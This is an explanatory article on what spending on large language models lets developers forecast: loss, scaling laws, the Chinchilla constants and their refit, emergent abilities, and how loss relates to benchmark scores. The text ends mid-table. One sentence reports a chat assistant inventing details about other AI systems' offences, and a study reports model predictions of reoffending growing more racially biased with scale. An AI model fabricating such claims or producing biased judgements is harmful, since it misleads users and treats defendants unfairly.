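# Predictable progress, unpredictable abilities: what investment in large language models does and does not let us forecast

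## What is claimed to be predictable, and what is not?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and many tools for writing software run on these models. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts. For years developers improved models mostly by making them larger and training them on more data with more computation. Since the start of 2025, according to the same report, gains have come increasingly from later stages of training and from extra computation when the models are used.

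Before a large training run is far along, a developer can estimate quite accurately how well the finished model will predict text on average. Predicting which specific tasks the model will be able to do, such as adding long numbers or writing a working program, is much harder. Developers have sometimes discovered an important ability only after releasing the model.

### How developers train a language model

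Training begins with text that software has split into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are useless. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable in similar contexts. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, compares this to autocomplete. This first stage of training is called pretraining and takes weeks or months.

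Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its loss. They take text that the model did not see in training, record the probability *p* it gave to each token that came next, and average −log *p* over all the tokens. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0, one that always gave it 1/2 would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 1/100 would have a loss of 4.6. Every token has equal weight in the average, so a digit in the answer to a sum counts as much as a comma.

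Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the field's standard approximation, in which training compute is about 6 × *N* × *T*, where *N* is the number of active parameters and *T* is the number of tokens. For each token, making the prediction takes roughly two operations per active parameter, and working out the correction takes roughly four. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) reports that its V4-Pro model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time, and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. By this approximation, that took about 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

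Pretraining produces a base model, which mainly continues text. Given an instruction, it may well write more instructions, because the text might continue that way. Developers therefore add further training, called post-training. DeepSeek, for instance, trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, first on high-quality examples and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that meet some criterion of success. It then trained a single model to do what the specialists had learned to do.

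Testers find out what a model can do by using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. BIG-Bench, which appears throughout this literature, is a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks. A developer who can forecast a model's loss cannot necessarily forecast its benchmark score, because the two are different quantities.

### Where the claim comes from

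Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, first stated the claim in full in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). The paper names four features that set large generative models apart.

Smooth general scaling makes forecasting easier. If developers increase parameters, data and compute together in the right proportions, the loss falls along a predictable curve (a power law), and on average this goes together with better results on many tasks. The other features make forecasting harder. Specific abilities can scale abruptly. Ganguli and colleagues cite arithmetic and programming, where scores barely moved over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. Inputs are open-ended, so an ability may stay unknown until somebody types a request that reveals it. Outputs are open-ended too, and can be hard to predict from the request.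 When the researchers asked a chat assistant to say something offensive, it replied with a list of offences by other AI systems, with some invented details.

A year later, Bowman, who was at New York University and Anthropic, made two claims. Language models predictably become more capable as investment grows, even without targeted innovation, and many of their important behaviours emerge unpredictably as a by-product of that investment. He supports the first claim with OpenAI's early models. The original GPT could do simple text-labelling but could not generally write coherent text, while GPT-3 was useful across a wide range of language tasks. Their designs hardly differ, but GPT-3 took roughly 20,000 times as much computation to train. He illustrates the second claim by saying that a laboratory that trains a larger model than any before it is "buying a mystery box". The laboratory can be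 confident of getting valuable new abilities, but can say little about which ones they will be or what precautions they will require.

Bowman's first proposition goes further than the evidence he gives for it. "More capable" suggests skill at tasks, but scaling laws (the fitted formulas behind such forecasts) generally predict only the loss, as he says a page later. Ganguli and colleagues say, more cautiously, that a lower loss tends to correlate loosely with better performance on many tasks. Their footnote that smooth general scaling does not imply smooth scaling on any particular task deserves more prominence. They also note that the tasks people usually measure are not the only ones that matter.

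With that caveat, the two halves of the claim do not conflict, because they concern different quantities. Any one task covers a tiny part of what a model can output, so performance on it can change quickly while overall performance changes slowly. Ganguli and colleagues compare this with the weather, which is less predictable from day to day than in its seasonal averages. The comparison is fair but limited. Daily temperatures scatter above and below a seasonal mean, whereas the scores in question stay near zero while models grow a hundredfold or more, and then climb. Ganguli and colleagues concede that it is not clear when or why this happens. Meteorologists also know beforehand which quantities to forecast, but nobody has a complete list of the things a language model might do.

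Both papers mostly assemble earlier findings, and Bowman describes his claims as views reasonably widespread among the researchers who build these models, largely in private laboratories. The claim has since spread well beyond those laboratories. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) said that capabilities improve overall with scale, but that growth in specific ones had been hard to predict. Its 2026 successor says much the same and adds that researchers disagree about how unpredictable the leaps are. Some of that disagreement is about measurement. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the best-known objection, made by Schaeffer and colleagues in 2023, that the choice of scoring rule makes the leaps look sudden.

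### Four things one might try to forecast

How predictable large language models are depends on what we try to predict. Of the four main targets, the loss is the easiest to predict, followed by the average result over many tasks, then the score on one named task, and lastly behaviour that nobody has thought to test.

Loss is the easiest quantity to predict. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a curve to the losses of small models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at partial results from it, the team used this curve to accurately predict the model's final loss on in-house code that was not in the training set.

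Average performance over many tasks is harder to predict precisely than loss, because the forecast relies on a correlation between loss and performance. Results on the 202 BIG-Bench tasks that Bowman shows improve with scale overall, but an average does not always improve smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports results on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that pools 57 subjects from history to law. Three families of models did no better than guessing on the pooled score at around 10²² FLOP of training compute, and far better than guessing at 3 to 5 × 10²³. Averaging over many tasks therefore helps a forecaster only if the tasks improve at different scales.

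Performance on a single task is much harder to predict. As models grow, their scores on any one of the same BIG-Bench tasks can improve gradually, improve abruptly, stay level, get worse or fluctuate. Some forecasts still succeed. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rate on problems from HumanEval, a set of Python programming exercises, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. The team left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest by difficulty into six groups. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. The method requires problems that even the small models solve at least once in a large number of attempts, so it cannot predict a skill that small models lack altogether. OpenAI also reports a task on which accuracy had fallen as models grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

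Behaviour that nobody has thought to test is the hardest to predict, because there is no score to extrapolate. The standard examples come from GPT-3. Its ability to learn a practical task from a few examples in the prompt was apparently discovered only after training. Its ability to get better answers by writing out intermediate steps, known as chain-of-thought reasoning, was discovered several months after OpenAI had made the model widely available. As of 2023, Bowman knew of no procedure that could rule out another such surprise.

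"Unpredictable" can mean several things here. A forecaster may be sure that models will eventually pass a certain test but not know at what scale. Wei and colleagues warn that this scale may not be fixed, since better training data can bring out an ability in a smaller model. Or the forecaster may expect the next model to be better at coding but not know by how much. Bowman's mystery box is mainly about which abilities will appear. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) divides that problem into what a model of a given size, trained on a given amount of text, will be able to do, and what full set of abilities such models could ever develop, which may be unbounded.

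It can also be hard to know which abilities an existing model already has. When users discovered chain-of-thought reasoning in GPT-3, the model's parameters had not changed since its release; the users had found a better way to prompt it. More varied testing might have helped them find the ability earlier, but a more accurate scaling law would not have. Even official accounts mix this problem with that of predicting what future models will be able to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates unpredictable emergence with a sharp improvement in adding large numbers, which it says came once people prompted models to work step by step.

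### Abrupt is not the same as unforeseen

Much of the confusion in this area comes from the term "emergent". Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and conclude that nobody could predict it simply by extrapolating from the smaller ones. This conclusion only rules out forecasting a score by extending its own past trend, and leaves open whether some other measurement on the small models would have given warning.

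Later authors have often dropped the qualification. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that most of the roughly 100 papers in a recent review simply equate emergence with the discontinuous appearance of an ability. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) criticizes the definition for giving the false impression that only sudden, unpredictable abilities can be emergent. It is better to ask separately whether a gain is abrupt and whether it is unforeseen, since it can be one without the other. A gain is abrupt if the score rises steeply over a small increase in scale, and unforeseen if nobody forecast it or knew of it.

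An abrupt gain can sometimes be forecast. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) re-examined four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent, using many more models to fill the gaps between the few points on the original graphs. The jumps turned out to be steep but smooth S-shaped curves, and it was often possible to forecast where the steep part would begin using only models that scored slightly above chance. This result should not be overstated, since the tasks were already known for jumping and the researchers never had to guess which ones to watch.

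In the opposite case, Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, using records on defendants arrested in Broward County, Florida, and prompts from an earlier experiment with human subjects. The models were not built for this purpose, and the researchers say they should not be used for it. Accuracy nevertheless rose with model size, reaching 63% for the largest model, at 52 billion parameters. COMPAS, a dedicated risk-scoring algorithm, reached 66% on the same data. Racial bias also grew with model size. When the prompt mentioned race, the largest model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

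Accuracy in this experiment rose gradually, and the bias ratio rose smoothly once it began to increase at around 12 billion parameters. Ganguli and colleagues speak of "abrupt emergence" here, but their measurements do not show a jump. The ability had gone unnoticed because people did not normally ask language models to predict reoffending.

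## How well does spending on training predict a model's loss?

Money buys training compute, and compute lowers a model's loss. The relationship between compute and loss follows a simple formula. A developer that keeps its methods and data fixed, and tunes its trial runs well, can use this formula to forecast the loss of a much larger run. The relationship between money and compute is less regular, and better training methods keep changing the loss that a given amount of compute can achieve.

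### From money to compute

How many operations a dollar buys depends on what chips cost to buy or rent, how fast they run, and how much of the time the training software keeps them busy. But Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues point out in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that a laboratory often knows in advance how many chips it will have and for how long, so it can treat the compute for a planned run as given.

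An outsider who sees only a company's total spending can predict a model's loss less well, because most of the money does not go to the final training run. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that experiments make up the larger part of the cost of developing a model. A company could therefore double its research budget without doubling the compute used to train its largest model. Over longer periods, training compute has grown fairly steadily. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year.

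### From compute to loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) established in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a language model's loss follows a power law in each of three quantities, the number of parameters, the amount of data and compute, as long as the other two aren't limiting performance. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. In a power law, each doubling of the input multiplies the output by a fixed factor, which was about 0.95 for the effect of parameters on loss. Some of these trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude.

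Kaplan and colleagues found that changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected the loss. This makes forecasting much easier, since forecasters would otherwise need a separate forecast for every design decision.

Hoffmann and colleagues, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted the results with a formula that has since become standard:

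L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*L* is the loss at the end of pretraining, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants, which the researchers choose so that the formula matches their training runs as closely as possible.

*E* is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. After "the winning number was", for example, a perfect model would still have to spread its probability over many tokens. A/N^α is the additional loss from the model's limited size, which would remain even if training were perfect. B/D^β is the additional loss from having seen only a finite sample of text and made only a finite number of adjustments. Each of these two terms shrinks only when its own quantity grows, so a developer who keeps adding text to a model of fixed size will approach a loss of E + A/N^α but never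 get below it.

Compute limits both quantities at once, because training takes about 6*ND* operations. With a fixed budget *C*, a larger model has to make do with fewer tokens. To find the best split, substitute D = C/(6N) into the formula and set the derivative with respect to *N* to zero. This gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best split, in other words, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more data. Solving for *N* and *D* shows that the best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best number of tokens as C^(α/(α+β)). If developers follow this rule, the two terms shrink in the same proportion as compute grows, and the formula reduces to

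L = E + K × C^(−αβ/(α+β))

where *K* is another constant. The part of the loss above *E* is therefore a power law in compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) carries the algebra one step further and shows that the best number of tokens per parameter changes as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). Since fitted values of α and β come out close to each other, this ratio hardly changes, and the usual advice is to increase parameters and data equally.

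### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They also trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. For a model of that size the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Model size accounts for 0.083 of this and data for 0.163. Suppose a developer has ten times the compute and splits the increase evenly, so that parameters and tokens each grow √10 times, or about 3.2 times. The model then has 221 billion parameters and trains on 4.4 trillion tokens, and the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118, or about 1.86.

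Using ten times the compute lowers the loss by less than 0.08. This means the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct tokens rises from 14.4% to 15.5%. The formula does not predict whether such a gain matters for any practical task.

The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points by reading the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original paper's graphs. They then refitted the formula, getting E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The original researchers confirmed that their fitting software had stopped before it reached the best values. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 added to the error, inflating the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset because *D* is so large.

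The following table gives the losses under both sets of constants. It starts from Chinchilla, with all additional compute split evenly between parameters and tokens.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Constants of 2022 | Refit of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ (Chinchilla) | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Without limit | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The two columns differ by about 0.04 at Chinchilla's scale and by 0.13 at the limit. So a forecaster could use either set for the next model or two, but the sets give considerably different estimates of how much improvement is left in total. Most of that difference comes from *E*, which nobody can observe directly.

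The constants published in 2022 imply that a model of Chinchilla's scale should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues used 20, which agrees with two other methods in their paper. The refit resolves this inconsistency by giving about 20. For runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, though, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the data are consistent with any ratio from 4 to 40.

This uncertainty affects the budget more than the forecast. By the refitted formula, a model twice Chinchilla's size trained on half as many tokens would have a loss about 0.004 higher, which is a small error in a forecast. But a model with Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters could reach that same loss with about a seventh less compute, which would save a lot of money on a large run.

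### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

Before 2022, developers followed different advice from Kaplan and colleagues, who had concluded that as compute (C) increases, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues summarize this as putting ten times the compute into a model 5.5 times larger, trained on 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers built GPT-3 and several later models this way. DeepMind's Gopher, for instance, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

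Hoffmann and colleagues estimated exponents of about 0.5 for both parameters and training data, and tested their estimate against the older rule. With 10²¹ FLOP, a model of 2.8 billion parameters reached a lower loss than one of 4.7 billion, about the size the older rule recommended. They then trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla predicted text better on every part of a large and varied test collection, though they warn that with so much more training data, it may have seen more of the test text. According to the formula, Chinchilla's advantage in loss was between half and four-fifths of the improvement expected from ten times the compute, depending on the constants used.

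Two years later, researchers found out why the first study had gone wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected the learning rate, which sets how much each batch of text changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, but Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every model, however short its training. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation and several others in more than 900 training runs. They first reproduced the old result on a collection of web text, getting an exponent of 0.84 for model size, and then corrected one suspected problem at a time.

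Kaplan and colleagues had left out the operations in the model's last layer, which produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This layer accounts for only about a tenth of the computation in the larger models but about nine-tenths in the smallest. Including it lowered the exponent to 0.71. They had also used a warm-up, a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero, of 1.6 billion tokens. That was at least as long as the best run for small models. These models needed extra data just to get through the warm-up, so larger models seemed to need hardly any more data than small ones. A shorter warm-up brought the exponent to 0.60. Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run, which Hoffmann and colleagues had thought essential, only brought it to 0.57. Choosing the learning rate, the batch size and one other setting separately for each model size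 brought it to 0.50, even without lowering the learning rate during training.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute most of the discrepancy to how the first study counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had excluded the embedding parameters, which convert each token into a list of numbers and make up a large share of a small model. Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's formula to simulate models in Kaplan's size range, counted parameters as Kaplan had, and got exponents between 0.74 and 0.78. They also trained five very small models, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded the embeddings.

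The two explanations attribute different shares of the error to each cause, but both concern choices that distort results for small models and hardly matter for large ones. The episode is a warning for forecasters because the original points lay on a straight line over many orders of magnitude, and the line was still a poor guide to larger models. Hoffmann's law may have a milder version of the same fault, because the researchers noticed a slight curve in their results and say they may still be overestimating the best size for large models.

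### Same recipe, same data, sound tuning

The constants in the formula are specific to one training method and one dataset, with settings close to the best available. Changing any of these can shift the curve.

Developers constantly change how they train models, mostly for the better. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves roughly every eight months. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that language models became 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. If such gains arrived steadily regardless of what developers spent, a forecaster could multiply the growth in compute by the growth in efficiency.

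Gundlach and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. They removed a small model's modern components one by one and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements each saved less than half of the compute. Together they reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 compared with an older design, while multiplying the separate gains would have suggested 21.7. Further innovations from the literature brought the total at small scale to a factor of less than 100, far short of 22,000.

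Much of the remainder seems to come from two changes that help more as models get larger. One is the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. In these experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. The other is the switch from Kaplan's proportions to Hoffmann's. When extrapolated to 2023 compute levels, the two changes account for 88% of the gains (on a logarithmic scale) that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

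That last figure depends on a very long extrapolation, since their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and nobody knows how many developers used Kaplan's proportions. But if the general picture is right, growth in efficiency results partly from growth in spending. A forecast that efficiency will keep rising rapidly while budgets stay flat would then be too optimistic.

The formula's constants also depend on the training text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, and got 1.87 for *E* and 0.35 for both exponents. Kaplan and colleagues add that the constants depend on how the software splits text into tokens, because the loss is an average per token. The losses that two companies report are therefore generally not comparable. The advice on splitting compute between model size and data carries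 over better. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on C4 and on computer code, the exponents for model size were 0.50 and 0.53. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the loss on text unlike the training data was higher by a roughly constant amount, but improved in step with the loss on the training data.

The formula also assumes that fresh text is available. Nearly all of Hoffmann's runs were short enough to avoid repeating any text, and the researchers left training on repeated data to future work. They projected that the best use of compute would require about 21 trillion tokens for a model with one trillion parameters and about 216 trillion for one with ten trillion. DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. A developer who runs out of new text can still spend more on parameters, but then only the term A/N^α shrinks, and each additional dollar reduces the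 loss by less.

Tuning may be the condition researchers most often fail to meet. Lourie and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, fitted the formula to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested its predictions on a model with 268 million. For each size they tried many combinations of hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, such as the learning rate, and kept the best result. With 4 combinations per size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the results were too noisy for a reliable fit. With 64, a law was clearly visible but imprecise, and with 256, it predicted the larger model's loss accurately.

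Small models need careful tuning because they are more sensitive to their settings. Lourie and colleagues tried random combinations of settings, and 7.9% came close to the best possible loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Poor tuning therefore worsens the loss of small models more than that of large ones, which gives a curve fitted to the results the wrong slope. The method of counting parameters mattered less. Six different methods all gave a reasonable fit to the loss, which suggests that the issue Pearce and Song raised matters more for dividing a budget than for forecasting loss.

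The result is encouraging for researchers without large budgets, since one run with a billion parameters costs as much as about 65,000 runs with 4 million parameters. But tuning the settings this thoroughly for every combination of model size and amount of data is still a lot of work. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) notes that fitting Hoffmann's formula is more demanding than fitting a curve for compute alone, because it requires near-optimal losses across a wide range of such combinations.

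### How far a forecast can reach

Even a well-fitted law becomes unreliable when extrapolated far beyond its data. Lourie and colleagues tested their law on a model eight times the size of the largest one used to fit it, or roughly 60 times the compute. To examine predictions for still larger models, they fitted the law several times, each time to a separate set of 128 runs. The curves agreed closely near the data but diverged further out, mainly because the estimates of *E*, the floor on loss, varied so much. Small models have losses far above this floor, so their results provide little information about its value.

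In one of their comparisons, the assumption about *E* changed the forecast. The researchers tested whether a transformer works better with its normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range, before or after each main processing step. Placing them before worked better in the range they tested. When the researchers extrapolated with a separate value of *E* for each design, placing them after eventually became better, but this did not happen when they assumed one common value. The same training runs support either forecast, and researchers cannot use small models to test which assumption is right.

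*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports a similar problem in the data behind Hoffmann's formula. The formula fits the whole set of runs well, but when it was fitted only to the runs that used less compute, its predictions for the others became less accurate as the gap in compute widened.

The accurate forecast of GPT-4's loss was impressive because it extrapolated across a factor of about 10,000 in compute. OpenAI used a curve in compute alone, L(C) = aC^b + c, where *c* plays the role of *E* and *b* is negative. Tuning a model of GPT-4's size by trial and error was impractical, so OpenAI designed its training system to behave the same way at every scale and trained the small models with the same methodology as the large one. This met the conditions of the law about as well as anyone could. However, it is a single success reported by OpenAI itself,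 which did not disclose GPT-4's size, training compute or data. Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation or know whether other forecasts failed.

OpenAI's HumanEval forecast, which was good for most groups of problems, relied on a similar curve. OpenAI averaged the negative logarithm of each problem's pass rate, rather than the pass rate itself, and found that this average fell approximately as a power law in compute. The average resembles the loss, which is also an average of negative logarithms of probabilities. OpenAI notes that results on a single problem sometimes get worse as models grow, so the power law describes groups of problems rather than each problem.

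OpenAI correctly predicted GPT-4's loss but did not forecast its result on Hindsight Neglect, a task in which a model has to judge whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. The task came from a competition for tasks on which larger models do worse. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

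## Does a lower loss mean better results on tests?

A lower loss usually goes with better test results when the results are averaged over many tasks and the models were trained on the same data. Under those conditions, researchers have forecast averages quite accurately. Loss predicts results on a single task much less reliably. Loss on ordinary text is also a poor guide to which models from different developers are better at hard problems.

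### Forecasting an average

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three text collections, C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. Their forecasts have two stages. A scaling law first predicts the loss from the training compute and the number of tokens per parameter. A second formula then converts the loss into an error rate:

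Err = ε − k × e^(−γL)

*L* is the loss on a fixed sample of text, and Err is the share of questions the model gets wrong, averaged over the tasks. The constants ε, *k* and γ come from smaller models. A model with a very high loss has an error rate of about ε. As the loss falls, e^(−γL) grows and the error rate drops further below ε. If γ were 1, lowering the loss by 0.1 would widen the gap between ε and the error rate by about a tenth.

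For each text collection, Gadre and colleagues fitted the second formula to six small training runs and used it to predict the error rates of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which took about 20 times as much compute to train as the six runs together. The table shows how far off the predictions were, as a percentage of the actual error rates.

| Training data | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
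|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA consist of school science questions. In LAMBADA the model must supply the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag it must pick the most plausible continuation of a scene. The forecast for HellaSwag was off by about 80% for two of the three collections, but the forecast for the average was never off by more than 3%.

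These forecasts of the average needed a fairly large model in the fit. When Gadre and colleagues left out the largest of the six, with 1.4 billion parameters, the forecast error for RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. That model accounted for about nine-tenths of the compute. The other five were enough to predict the big model's loss to within 0.7%, so forecasting test results took about ten times as much compute as forecasting loss.

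The choice of tasks also matters. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 tasks and kept the 17 on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 percentage points above chance. They report that adding tasks near chance level does not invalidate their results. Still, the main forecasts cover skills that small models already had to some degree, so they provide little evidence about skills that small models lack.

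*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) predicts a model's score on CORE, a benchmark that combines many tasks, without using the model's loss on general text. For each of 17 tasks, it predicts the loss on the answers from compute and then the accuracy from that loss. It then averages the 17 predicted accuracies and rescales the result to the full benchmark. For a model kept out of the fit, the predicted score was 0.3837 and the actual score was 0.3865. That model took about 10²¹ FLOP to train, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute in the largest runs today.

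### Why averaging helps, and when it stops helping

Suppose a forecaster predicts the scores on *n* tasks and typically misses each by σ points (the standard deviation of the errors). Some predictions will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel when the scores are averaged. If the errors are independent and have no overall bias, the typical error of the average is σ/√n. With 17 tasks and a typical error of 10 points on each, the predicted average will typically be off by about 2.4 points.

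Less cancels if the errors tend to go the same way. If any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their sum is nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Adding tasks shrinks only the second term in the brackets. With a correlation of 0.25 and the same 10-point errors, the average of 17 tasks will be off by about 5.4 points, and an unlimited number of tasks would only bring that down to 5. Adding tasks does not reduce a bias that affects every forecast equally.

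This suggests that the 0.05% error for RedPajama was partly luck. The four single-task errors in that row are typically about 16%. If they are representative and the errors on the 17 tasks are independent, the forecast of the average would be off by about 4%. This calculation is rough because Gadre and colleagues fitted their formula directly to the average instead of averaging 17 separate forecasts.

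Test scores are strongly correlated with one another. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) hid half of each model's known benchmark scores and predicted them from the rest. For 35 of 49 benchmarks, the median error was below 15% of the true score. Correlation alone does not spoil a forecast, since the loss may predict what the tasks have in common. But a forecast can fail if an unforeseen change affects many tasks at once, such as adding a lot of scientific text to the training data. Averaging also cannot smooth out a jump when scores on many tasks rise together, which may be why the pooled MMLU score in Wei and colleagues' results rose so steeply.

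### The same loss from the same data

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) examined how far the relation between loss and test results carries over from one model to another. They used over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training, and compared each one's loss on general text with its loss on the tokens of the correct answers to test questions. The two losses followed a smooth curve. The researchers then trained new models, changing one element of the training at a time, and checked whether these still fell on the curve.

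Changing the model's size, the length of text it could take in at once, or the training settings hardly moved the curve. Changing how the software splits text into tokens usually moved it only a little. So did replacing the transformer with Mamba, a very different network that processes text in sequence and keeps a running summary. Only changing the training data moved the curve a lot.

One of their comparisons shows how much the data matters. They trained two Mamba models with 421 million parameters on about 8 billion tokens each, one from C4 and the other from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for their educational value. Averaged over five collections of general text, the models' losses were nearly equal, at 3.61 for the C4 model and 3.63 for the FineWeb-Edu model. On the test questions, however, the C4 model's loss was 4.75 and the FineWeb-Edu model's was 3.88. A transformer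 of similar size trained on C4 had a loss of 4.78 on the questions, almost the same as the Mamba model trained on the same data. The two designs differed more when both were trained on FineWeb-Edu, but only by 0.16.

The two models' average losses matched, at about 3.6, because their different strengths largely cancelled out. The FineWeb-Edu model predicted educational pages better, and the C4 model predicted ordinary web pages better. But on MMLU, the FineWeb-Edu model had a loss of 2.14, compared with 5.04 for the C4 model, which makes sense because MMLU tests academic subjects. The C4 model was slightly better on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense. A forecaster who knew only the average losses would have missed these differences.

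Lourie and colleagues, in their study of small-scale experiments, call the link the "perplexity–capability correspondence" (perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss). They mean that models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities, as long as the training data stays fixed. This goes beyond the results of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who measured the loss on correct answers, not the share of questions a model gets right. In their experiments, a Mamba model never did better than guessing on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder science questions, even though its loss on the correct answers followed the curve as usual.

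Lourie and colleagues checked accuracy themselves and found that, on several easy tasks, two versions of the transformer had about the same accuracy whenever they had the same loss, but the models were very small. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found some models that deviated from the curve, possibly because those models used the same parameters in their first and last layers. They also cite earlier work in which adding layers gradually during training changed how loss translated into accuracy. The correspondence is therefore a good working assumption for the usual ways of training, but developers should check it again when they try something unusual.

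Loss and test results are only weakly related across finished models from different developers. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, by their loss on 10 million tokens of web text and by their accuracy on six difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. The rank correlation averaged 0.36, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. It was only 0.25 for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The models differed in both their pretraining data and their post-training, as released models usually do, so the experiment does not show which difference mattered more.

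### What happens on single tasks

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined the results of Gadre and colleagues task by task and sorted the 46 tasks into six types.

| Type of scaling | What happens to the score as the loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable | It improves smoothly, close to a straight line once the loss has been suitably transformed |
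| Inverse | It gets worse |
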